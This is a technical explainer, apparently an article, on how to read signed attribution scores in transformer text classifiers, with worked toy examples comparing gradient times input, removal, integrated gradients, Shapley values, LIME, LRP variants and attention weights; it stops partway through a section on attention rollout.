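# Reading signed attribution scores in transformer classifiers: what plus and minus mean, and why methods disagree

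## What a signed attribution score is

A text classifier takes a piece of writing and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. For a given prediction, an attribution method assigns each token of the text (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) an attribution score for how much it contributed. Many methods produce both positive and negative scores, and people commonly take a negative score to mean that the token counts against the predicted class. Ribeiro and colleagues used this reading when they introduced LIME, a popular attribution method. In their example, which Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) quote in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, sneezing and headache contribute to a model's prediction of flu, and "no fatigue" is evidence against it.

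That reading is sometimes right. When it is right depends on what the classifier computes and on what the attribution method compares.

### From sentence to label

Most text classifiers today are transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. For tasks that output a label, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) still recommends the encoder-only kind, such as BERT, which takes fewer resources to adapt than a model that generates text.

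Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline* follows the sentence "I hate this so much!" through a small classifier of this kind. A tokenizer splits the sentence into five words and an exclamation mark, adds a marker at each end, and maps each of the eight tokens to an integer ("hate" is 5223). The model's first layer replaces each integer with a list of 768 numbers, the token's embedding. A stack of transformer layers then updates these lists. Each layer has a self-attention step, which mixes information from all the other tokens into each token's list, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. After a few layers, the list at the position of "hate" contains information about the other tokens as well as that word.

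The last part of the model is a classification head, usually one or a few simple layers, which turns the result into one raw number per class, called a logit. The sentiment classifier in *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) has 395 million parameters and five classes, and its head takes as input only the list at the position of the start marker. In such a design, a word can affect the label only through what the attention steps have carried to that position.

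For "I hate this so much!" the logits are 4.17 for "negative" and −3.35 for "positive". A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit $z_k$ and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is 0.9995 for "negative" and 0.0005 for "positive", and the model predicts the class with the larger value. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, here about 7.5, so adding 10 to both logits would not change them.

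### One score per token

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) sets out the attribution task for classifiers like this one. The input is a list of *T* tokens, and the classifier computes a score for each class. The attribution method takes the score of the predicted class and returns a list of *T* numbers, one for each token. The tokens include the start and end markers unless someone leaves them out.

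Some methods treat each token as a unit that is either present or missing, and produce one score per token directly. Others work on the embeddings and produce a score for each coordinate, which would give 6,144 scores for the eight tokens above. The scores for a token's coordinates are usually added to get a single score for that token, as in the code of a tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution.

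Readers usually see these numbers as colour-coded text rather than as a list, according to *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023). The colours have no standard meaning. SHAP, another popular method and library, uses red in its plots for text that raises the output and blue for text that lowers it. Argilla, a tool for labelling data, uses blue for positive scores and red for negative ones.

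The documentation page for SHAP's *text plot* has a real example, a mostly favourable review of a Mel Brooks comedy about homelessness. The scores explain the logit of the positive class, which is −2.17 before any of the text is counted and 3.63 for the full review. "But" receives +2.49, "lovable" +2.39 and "impressive" +2.22, while "Many of the jokes fall flat", which the software treats as one block, receives −0.78. The positive scores add up to 12.15 and the negative ones to −6.35, giving a net of 5.80, which is the change in the logit from −2.17 to 3.63.

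Most of these signs look sensible, but not all. The reviewer praises the film as "easily the most underrated" in the director's body of work, yet both blocks that make up this phrase have negative scores. A word's sign can also change from one text to the next, because an attribution score applies to one token in one prediction. "But" has a score of −0.114 in the review that accompanies SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, where "entertaining" has a score of +0.085.

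### The linear case

There is a kind of model in which the sign is unambiguous. A linear model multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, together with a constant *b*. To say how much an input contributed, one needs something to compare it with, and this is the baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of the tokens or for an ordinary case. The score is then

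$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They use the average input as the baseline and assume that the inputs are independent. With a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to weight times value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly inspect this product to debug linear models.

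Suppose an invented model counts words and computes a score for "positive", with a constant of 0.3. Its input is the review "slow but great".

| Word | Weight | Count | Score against an empty text | Average count per review | Score against the average review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −1.35 |
| but | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.5 | +0.1 |
| great | +2.0 | 1 | +2.0 | 0.1 | +1.8 |
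| Sum | | | +0.3 | | +0.55 |

The model's output is 0.6 for this review, 0.3 for an empty text and 0.05 for the average review, so each column of scores adds up, as it should, to the difference between the output for this review and the output for that column's baseline. Against the empty text, the minus on "slow" means exactly that the word lowered the output by 1.5, whatever else the review contains.

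The word "but" has a negative weight, so its score is negative when the baseline is an empty review. Its score is positive when the baseline is the average review, because this review has one "but" and the average review has one and a half. Both scores are correct. Even with arithmetic this simple, readers need to know the baseline to interpret the sign.

A token's removal effect is the output with the token present minus the output with it removed or replaced, all else unchanged. Deleting "but" from the review would raise the output from 0.6 to 0.8, so the removal effect of "but" is −0.2. This matches the score against the empty text and has the opposite sign to the score against the average review.

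### Target, baseline and sharing rule

A transformer has no fixed weight for "but" because self-attention makes each word's effect depend on the words around it. This dependence is called an interaction, and an attribution method needs a rule for dividing a joint effect among the words that produced it. In any model, therefore, three choices determine the sign of a score: the output being explained (the target), the baseline, and the rule that divides the difference between the target's value on the input and its value on the baseline.

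Changing the target class can change the sign of a word's score. *Fine-tuning Electra and interpreting with Captum Integrated Gradients*, a notebook by elsanns, shows this with a two-class sentiment classifier. For the same model and sentence, a favourable word appears in green when the target is the positive class and in red when it is the negative class.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a minimal example of how the baseline affects scores when inputs interact. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes on the way from the baseline to the input, gives each input a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

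The sharing rule alone can change the sign of a score. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 0 for an empty text, −0.5 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and +1 for "not bad". These numbers are invented, but they follow the usual pattern for negation. The rule has to divide a rise of 1 between the two words. One rule adds the words from left to right and credits each with the change it makes, which gives "not" −0.5 and "bad" +1.5. Adding them from right to left instead gives "bad" −3 and "not" +4. A third rule, the Shapley value, is the game-theory formula on which SHAP is based. It averages over the two orders and gives "not" +1.75 and "bad" −0.75. With the same model, target and baseline, "bad" is therefore positive under the first rule and negative under the other two.

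All three divisions add up to 1. The name for this property is completeness: the scores sum to the target's value on the input minus its value on the baseline,

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Lundberg and Lee call completeness local accuracy. Many methods, though not all, satisfy it by design, and it is useful for checking that the scores add up correctly, as with the 5.80 in the Brooks review. But it constrains the signs very little. If the target is lower on the input than on the baseline, at least one score must be negative, but completeness does not determine which. A sum of 1 is as compatible with scores of +4 and −3 as with two scores of 0.5.

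Removal effects do not generally satisfy completeness. Setting either input of Sarpong and Commey's product to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input has a removal effect of 1. The two effects sum to 2, twice the difference to be explained. In "not bad", the removal effect of "bad" is +1.5 because "not" alone scores below "not bad", whereas the averaging rule gave "bad" a score of −0.75. Deleting "bad" would therefore make the classifier score the text as less positive, although a reader might take the minus sign to mean the opposite.

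Sarpong and Commey themselves count five choices. They take the target as given, as the logit of a chosen class, and divide the rest more finely: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through the network's layers. They conclude that attribution results have meaning only relative to such choices and that studies should report them. Some recent work does, such as *DeltaTrace* (2026), which scores the prompt tokens of a language model that reasons before it answers. Its target is the log-probability of a fixed stretch of the response, and its baseline is a prompt in which the end-of-sequence token's embedding replaces those of the selected tokens. The paper describes positive and negative scores as support and opposition "under this reference".

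### What a reader may want to know

Someone who looks at a minus sign may want to know what the model did with the token, what would happen to the output if the token were different, or what the token indicates about the true label, such as whether the patient has flu or the reviewer liked the film. In the linear model with an empty baseline, one number is enough to answer the first two questions, but even there it may not be enough to answer the third.

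Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, show this with two features. The first is the signal of interest plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = d$. The best model subtracts the second from the first and recovers *s* exactly, so its weights are 1 and −1. With a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 3, the scores against a baseline of zero are +4 and −3. The −3 correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but it isn't evidence for a low signal, because the second feature carries no information about *s*.

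Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Exclamation marks could be one in film reviews. Suppose effusive writers use both "great" and exclamation marks freely, whatever they think of the film. A classifier could then learn to discount "great" when exclamation marks surround it, and would give the marks a negative weight even though they are equally common in good and bad reviews. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age as a correction. In their analysis, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and other methods can all give suppressors non-zero scores.

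The effect of a change also depends on where it is made. If $x_2$ rises by 1 in the input while $x_1$ stays fixed, the output falls by 1. But if the disturbance rises by 1 in the world, both features rise together and the output doesn't change. Attribution scores describe causal effects only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and Sarpong and Commey remark that authors rarely state those assumptions.

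Which question matters most depends on how the scores will be used. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares credit scoring with biological research and finds that a different version of SHAP suits each. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the lender's model did, whereas a biologist wants to find relationships in nature and cares about the model only as a way to find them.

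Users act on the signs of attribution scores. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with attribution methods. Nineteen of them counted opposite signs on a top feature as a disagreement, though nearly all thought the sizes of scores from different methods couldn't be compared. One recalled a loan denial to which a past bankruptcy contributed positively in one explanation and negatively in another, and would have trusted the model given the first explanation but not the second. The two explanations could both have been correct. If the feature counts bankruptcies, the applicant has one, and each bankruptcy raises the model's score for denial, then the feature's attribution is positive when the applicant is compared with applicants in general, who average close to none. It is negative when the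 comparison is with a group of rejected applicants who average two.

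## How the main methods compute a plus or a minus

An invented classifier gives the class "positive" a logit of 0 for an empty review, 2 for the review "superb", 2 for the review "flawless", and only 1 for "superb flawless". Each word favours the class on its own, but the second one is worse than redundant, perhaps because the training data contained fake reviews full of stacked praise. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are missing. Then

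$$f(a,b) = 2a + 2b - 3ab$$

reproduces all four logits. With (1, 1) as the input and (0, 0) as the baseline, there is a rise of 1 to explain.

Removal and gradient times input both give "superb" a score of −1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give it +0.5. LIME can give either sign depending on a setting, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give either sign depending on its rules and on how the function is written. The results differ because the methods measure different things, and none of them is an arithmetic error.

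### The slope at the input

A gradient is the rate at which the target changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For "superb" it is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 2 - 3b$$

which is −1 when "flawless" is present and +2 when it isn't. A negative gradient means that slightly more of this input would lower the target. The calculation involves no baseline.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the input's value:

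$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Each word gets a score of 1 × −1 = −1. These scores correctly describe the effect of counting "superb" slightly less, since the logit rises from 1 to 1.1 at *a* = 0.9. But they are a poor account of how the logit got from 0 to 1, because they sum to −2.

The method in effect extends the slope at the input in a straight line back to zero. In the lecture slides *Analysis methods in NLP*, Potts shows how this can fail, using an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The function $M(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, so the score is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at *x* = 0.

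### Taking one word out

Leave-one-out removal skips slopes and takes a token's removal effect as its score:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

For "superb" this is *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 1 − 2 = −1. The minus sign means that the logit is lower with the word than without it, given the rest of the text. This is the right score for predicting the effect of deleting "superb", which raises the logit from 1 to 2.

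However, adding the two removal effects doesn't give the effect of removing both words. Each word has a score of −1, but deleting both lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so together they count for the class.

Removal and gradient times input agree here only because *f* is a straight line in *a* for any fixed *b*. In the example from the slides, removing the input changes the output by 1, while the slope at the input is 0. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that removal takes one extra run of the model per token. But removal depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores.

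### From the baseline to the input

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope over the whole way from the baseline to the input, rather than taking it at the end:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The path is a straight line, so both words in the example grow together from 0 to 1, and each equals α at point α. The slope for "superb" is 2 − 3α, which starts at +2, reaches zero two thirds of the way along and ends at −1. Its average is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, and the two scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. A positive IG score therefore means that the rises along the path outweigh the falls, even if the token lowers the target at the input, as "superb" does here.

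Software replaces the integral with a sum. Potts's version takes the gradient at *m* evenly spaced points, at fractions 1/*m*, 2/*m*, ..., 1 of the way from the baseline to the input, then averages the gradients and multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. With too few steps, even the sign can be wrong. For the redundant pair, each score is −1 with one step (the same as gradient times input), −0.25 with two, 0 with three and +0.47 with fifty. Checking completeness reveals the problem, since with two steps the scores sum to −0.5 instead of 1.

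The Shapley value also starts from the baseline but switches whole words on, one at a time. For *n* tokens it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all tokens, *S* is a set of tokens already present, and *v*(*S*) is the target when only those are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before token *i*. With two words there are two orders. If "superb" comes first it changes the logit from 0 to 2, and if it comes second it changes the logit from 2 to 1. The average of +2 and −1 is +0.5.

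So +0.5 divides the rise from 0 to 1 fairly between the two words. As with "not bad", it shouldn't be used to predict the effect of an edit, because the word's effect in the full text is only one term in the average.

IG and Shapley values agree here, but they don't have to. If the interaction were −3*a*³*b* instead of −3*ab*, all four logits would stay the same, because *a*³ equals *a* when *a* is 0 or 1. The Shapley values depend only on those logits, so they would stay the same too. But IG would now give "superb" 2 − 3 × ¾ = −0.25 and "flawless" 2 − 3 × ¼ = +1.25. The minus sign would come entirely from intermediate inputs, which don't correspond to any actual text.

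Shapley values have a problem of cost. A text of 30 tokens has about a billion subsets, and Zafar and colleagues call the exact computation infeasible at about that length. SHAP's general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, works on a sample of subsets and finds the scores by regression. It looks for the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{c} k(c)\,\Big[f(c) - \phi_0 - \sum_{w \in c}\phi_w\Big]^2$$

where *c* is a shortened text, *f*(*c*) the model's output for it, $\phi_0$ the output for an empty text and *k*(*c*) a weight. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that, with all subsets included, the solution is the Shapley value.

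### A straight-line model of the neighbourhood

LIME is the same kind of regression with different weights. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes LIME as fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input. When the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the attribution scores. For text, LIME usually makes many copies of the input with some words deleted, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit.

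The redundant pair has only four copies: both words, either one, and neither. Suppose all four get equal weight. The best-fitting linear model is then

$$g(a,b) = 0.75 + 0.5a + 0.5b$$

so each word gets +0.5. Now suppose that every deleted word multiplies a copy's weight by *p*, so that the original has weight 1, the copies with one word have weight *p*, and the empty copy has weight *p*². Working through the least-squares equations gives a score of

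$$\phi_a = \frac{p}{1+p}\times 2 + \frac{1}{1+p}\times(-1) = \frac{2p-1}{1+p}$$

This is a weighted average of the word's effect when "flawless" is missing, +2, and its effect when "flawless" is present, −1. The score is +0.5 at *p* = 1, 0 at *p* = ½, and about −0.73 at *p* = 0.1, and it approaches −1 as *p* shrinks towards 0. Changing only the width of the neighbourhood can therefore move LIME's score from the Shapley value to the score given by removal.

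A LIME sign correctly describes the word's average effect across the altered copies, with the stated weights, but it may describe the original text badly. With equal weights, *g* predicts a logit of 1.75 for the full review, while the classifier gives 1. LIME also does not guarantee completeness. The scores sum to 1 when *p* = 1, but to 0 when *p* = ½.

### Passing the output back through the network

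Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers. It uses the internal structure of the network. The output becomes an amount of "relevance", and each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron *i* contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of neuron *j*, the basic rule, called the ε-rule, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

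The small number ε prevents division by zero. Relevance passes unchanged through any function that acts on one neuron at a time. The relevance that reaches each input token is that token's attribution score.

The fraction determines the sign of the relevance each contribution receives. A contribution with the same sign as the neuron's total receives relevance with the sign of the neuron's own relevance, and a contribution with the opposite sign to the total receives the reverse. A negative token score therefore means that the token's contributions, traced through the network by these rules, count on balance against the output. Some variants of LRP do not keep both signs. The α₁β₀-rule, which is common for images, passes relevance only to positive contributions, so no token can get a negative score if the output is positive and every layer uses the rule.

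In the redundant pair, the output of 1 is the sum of 2*a* = 2, 2*b* = 2 and −3*ab* = −3. The ε-rule gives these terms relevances of 2, 2 and −3. It is designed for sums, so it doesn't specify how to divide the product term's −3 between the two words. The table gives the results for several ways of dividing it.

| Treatment of the product | "superb" | "flawless" | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
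| Half to each word | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| All to "flawless" | +2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| All to "superb" | −1 | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| Half to each factor, with *f* written as *a*(2 − 3*b*) + 2*b* | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 1 |

The last row uses the same function and rule as the first but groups the terms differently, and this alone gives "superb" a minus. The product *a*(2 − 3*b*) equals −1, so *a* and the bracket receive −0.5 each. Inside the bracket, −3*b* contributes −3 to a total of −1, so it gets three times the bracket's relevance, −1.5, and the constant 2 gets +1.

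*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) holds that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions", but every row of the table has the right total once the constant is included. The same paper also lists implementation invariance, which requires that the scores depend only on the function and not on how it is implemented. IG, removal and Shapley values meet this requirement, but LRP doesn't.

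DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, is closely related to LRP, but it also runs the network on a baseline and passes back the differences between the two runs. Its original rules cover weighted sums and activation functions, so the redundant pair must be rewritten as $2a + 2b - 3\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which gives the same logit for all four texts. Between baseline and input, the sum inside the maximum rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the maximum rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore passes on half of each word's change, and "superb" gets 2 − 3 × ½ = +0.5. On the same network, LRP's ε-rule gives each word −1, as gradient times input does, and gives the constant inside the maximum +3. Sarpong and Commey list both connections in more general form. The ε-rule coincides with gradient times input in networks built from such maxima without constants, and one version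 of DeepLIFT approaches IG as the steps between baseline and input become small.

### A token is a vector

In a transformer, *a* and *b* are embeddings, which are lists of perhaps 768 numbers, so the gradient for one token has a slope for each number. Some slopes are positive and some are negative, so the token has no single sign.

One way to get a single number from the list of slopes is to add up their absolute values or their squares, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) do in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The result can't be negative, so it shows how sensitive the target is to a token but not the direction of the effect.

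Gradient times input keeps a sign because it multiplies each slope by the matching coordinate of the embedding and adds up the products. If a token had the embedding (2, −1) and slopes of 0.5 and 3, the products would be 1 and −3 and the score −2. The score is the rate at which the target changes as the embedding gets longer without changing direction, so stretching this embedding by 1% would lower the target by about 0.02. A stretched embedding is harder to interpret in terms of words, since the vocabulary has no entry for a slightly stronger "superb".

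The usual way to get one IG score per token is to add up the scores of the token's coordinates, as Potts (2022) does in a notebook. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, defend this step, arguing that the sum preserves completeness. They describe a positive total as supportive evidence and a negative one as opposing influence. In the redundant pair, "superb" has a positive IG score even though it lowers the logit in the actual text, so their description holds for the whole path from baseline to input, but not necessarily at the input itself.

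Removal, Shapley values and LIME have no such difficulty, because they switch a token on or off as a unit.

### Why attention and normalisation need their own rules

Two parts of the transformer cause problems for methods that work backwards from the output. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified both and proposed the rules that most later work builds on. Gradient times input can be read as a form of LRP with a fixed rule for each layer, so they could check layer by layer whether the total stays the same. LRP papers call this property conservation. It is like completeness, except that the scores must add up to the output itself instead of its difference from a baseline.

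The first trouble spot is self-attention. Leaving out some fixed matrices, an attention step computes each output position *j* as a weighted sum of the tokens' vectors,

$$y_j = \sum_i x_i\,p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position *j* pays to token *i*. The weights $p_{ij}$ come from a softmax over matching scores $q_{ij}$, and each matching score is itself a product of two token vectors, called a query and a key after a multiplication by learned matrices. So the input appears on both sides of the product $x_i p_{ij}$, just as it does in −3*ab*.

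Gradient times input counts a product once for each factor. In the redundant pair, each word gets the full −3, which is why the total is −2 and not 1. For attention, Ali and colleagues derive the corresponding excess. If the vectors and matching scores average zero under the attention weights, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

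Here *R* is the gradient-times-input score, *x* stands for the tokens being attended to, and *x′* stands for the tokens that attend to them. The last term, the excess, is zero if matching scores are unrelated to the tokens' content, which is unlikely because the model computes the scores from that content. The factor 2 appears because the key and the query each receive credit for the same effect. The excess can have either sign, so some attention heads count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

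Layer normalisation is the second trouble spot, and a worse one. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation (with a small constant ε added to the variance), which keeps values in a standard range. Under gradient times input,

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and ε at one millionth, about a millionth of the total gets through. This is because gradient times input measures how the output responds to scaling the input, and scaling doesn't change the normalised output. For example, the list (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it normalises to (1, −1). Doubling the list to (6, 2) gives the same result.

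Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating part of the calculation as constant. For attention, they take the weights $p_{ij}$ as given, which turns the step into an ordinary weighted sum, and apply the usual proportional rule:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

For normalisation, they treat the divisor as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, a linear step. In the example with (3, 1), the first output is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If that output has a relevance of 1, the first input gets 1.5 and the second gets −0.5, whereas gradient times input would give both almost exactly 0.

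You can apply these rules without programming them separately by treating the attention weights and the divisor as fixed numbers when the software calculates gradients, then running gradient times input as usual. Arras and colleagues prove that this gives the same scores as explicit LRP rules, and they extend it to a rule that divides products equally. In the redundant pair, holding the *a* in −3*ab* fixed gives slopes of +2 for "superb" and −1 for "flawless", as in the second row of the table above. Holding half of the product fixed gives 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 for each, as in the first row.

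Ali and colleagues tested conservation on transformers trained for film-review sentiment and for handwritten digits. Under their rules, the scores added up to nearly the output score, with small gaps that they explained by constants in the linear layers. The totals from plain gradient times input were far off, and for digits they almost moved in the opposite direction to the output. The new rules also ordered the words better. One test began with a text of blanks and restored the original words from the highest score to the lowest, which should bring back the right prediction quickly if the ordering is good. On the SST-2 film reviews, the area under the resulting curve was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with the attention rule, 0.907 with the normalisation rule and 0.908 with both, so nearly all of the gain came from normalisation. The test mainly measures whether the most helpful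 words come first, so it is weaker evidence about the sign of a word with a small score.

The attention rule holds the attention weights fixed, so a token's signed score reflects the content that attention carries from it but not its influence on where attention goes. A word such as "not" may affect the output partly by changing how much the model attends to other words, and its score leaves out that part of the effect.

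### AttnLRP and later work

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted the attention weights to receive relevance too. Their rule for a product of *N* factors gives each factor 1/*N* of the relevance. They show that this is what the Shapley value gives for a product when the baseline is zero, which is why "half to each word" matched the Shapley value in the redundant pair. In attention, half of the relevance goes to the content of the tokens and half to the attention weights, and the second half then has to travel back through the softmax. For a matching score $x_i$ with softmax output $s_i$, the rule is

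$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

The factor $x_i$ can reverse a sign. If an attention weight has positive relevance and the bracket is positive, but the matching score is negative, the score receives negative relevance. The rule also doesn't preserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax gives each of its *N* outputs the value 1/*N* even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output comes from a built-in constant rather than the inputs. For normalisation, they keep Ali and colleagues' rule and derive it.

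Which treatment of attention is better depends on the test. Achtibat et al. replaced tokens in order of their scores and compared how much the output of LLaMA 2-7b, a language model, changed when the most relevant tokens were replaced first and when the least relevant were. On film reviews, AttnLRP did best with 2.50, followed by the rules of Ali et al. with 1.72, IG with 1.23 and gradient times input with 0.12. You et al. instead compared scores with the effects of removing tokens in BERT. On short film reviews from the dataset SST, the average correlation was 0.52 for the rules of Ali et al., 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for IG. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two sets of LRP rules had almost the same correlation, 0.26 and 0.25.

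A low correlation with removal effects doesn't prove a method wrong, because removal isn't the right answer to every question, as the redundant pair shows. You et al. also rescaled the scores for each text to sum to one. If they did this by dividing by the total, they reversed every sign in texts where the total was negative. For example, removal effects of −1 and −1 would become +0.5 and +0.5. This could explain some of the correlations near zero.

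Their other finding, which doesn't depend on this, is that AttnLRP's scores can change with the order of multiplication even when the function stays the same. For example, they use AttnLRP's equal split to divide the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24, among its factors. The factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the product is grouped as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is grouped as 2 × (3 × 4). The removal effect is 24 for each factor under either grouping. They also built two small attention networks without a softmax that shared all their weights and differed only in which matrix product came first. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while a method that depends only on the function would give 1. An ordinary transformer can't be regrouped in exactly this way because it has a softmax between the two products, so the experiment shows a weakness in the rule but not how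 often it matters in practice.

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on a task where a language model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so the evidence should lie in the verb's subject. AttnLRP was best at identifying the subject in the BERT and Llama 3 models, but not in the GPT-2 models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also tried a measure based on sign alone, which counted a token as correct if it was in the subject and had a positive score, or was outside the subject and had a score of zero or less. In the smaller BERT model, AttnLRP got 38% of tokens right and LRP with Ali and colleagues' rules got 34%, while random scores would get 50%. Both methods therefore gave positive scores to most tokens outside the subject. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is wrong to assume that the sign separates relevant tokens from irrelevant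 ones.

Both treatments of attention remain in use. *RelP* (2025), which looks for the parts of a language model responsible for a given behaviour, holds the attention weights fixed. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, does the same and adds a guard to stop normalisation from "silently zeroing" relevance. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study errors of language models and acknowledges that the method relaxes conservation in exchange for scores that better reflect what the model does. *Playing the network backward* (2026) treats the different rules as versions of one backward recursion that differ in how they divide relevance among a neuron's inputs.

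Other papers extend what LRP covers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that software records when it runs a model, so a new architecture doesn't need its own implementation. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) addresses token position. Many transformers add a position embedding to each word embedding before the first layer, and an explanation that assigns relevance only to the word embedding leaves the position embedding's share out of the total.

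### Which totals still add up

| Method | Sum of all token scores in a transformer |
|---|---|
| Gradient, as a length | No fixed relation to the output |
| Gradient times input | No fixed relation to the output |
| Removal | No fixed relation to the output |
| LIME | No fixed relation to the output in general |
| Integrated gradients | Output minus baseline output, apart from the error of the numerical sum |
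| Shapley values | Output minus baseline output |
| LRP with attention weights held fixed | Output, minus what the model's constants absorb |
| AttnLRP | Output, minus what the model's constants and the softmax steps absorb |

IG and Shapley values satisfy completeness in a transformer because it follows from their definitions, regardless of the model's internal operations. DeepLIFT satisfies it as long as every operation in the network has a rule that preserves differences, but its original rules don't cover the products and softmaxes in attention.

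Nearly every linear layer in BERT adds a constant, called a bias, and LRP's ε-rule gives it a share of the relevance like any other contribution. Arras and colleagues note that the token scores add up to the logit exactly only when all biases are zero. Programmers can test an implementation by setting the biases to zero and checking the total. Some implementations redistribute the biases' share evenly over the inputs, which restores the total but moves every score up or down and can change the sign of a score close to zero.

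Even if LRP's scores summed exactly to its total, that total would differ from SHAP's. In the Brooks review, SHAP's scores sum to 5.80, the change in the logit from the hidden text to the full review. LRP doesn't compare against a run on a hidden text, so it would start from the full review's logit, 3.63. Because the two methods would divide different amounts, a token could get a plus from one and a minus from the other even if their sharing rules were the same.

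## How signs are dropped, pooled or recoloured before a reader sees them

Before anyone reads an attribution method's raw scores, software usually averages them over parts of the model, adds them up over coordinates and word pieces, rescales them and turns them into colours. Any of these steps can remove a minus sign or change what it means. Some methods for transformers can't produce negative scores.

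### Attention weights and rollout

Many people explain a transformer by displaying its attention weights. These come out of a softmax, so none is negative, and each position's weights over all the tokens sum to 1.

In an invented classifier with a single attention layer, the head predicts the label from the start marker. The marker puts 20% of its attention on itself, 50% on "superb" and 30% on "dull". An attention weight of 1 on "superb" would add 3 to the logit for "positive", the same weight on "dull" would subtract 4, and the marker's own content adds nothing. "Superb" therefore contributes 0.5 × 3 = +1.5 and "dull" contributes 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2. The attention weights, 0.5 and 0.3, are both positive, so they don't show that the two words move the logit in opposite directions.

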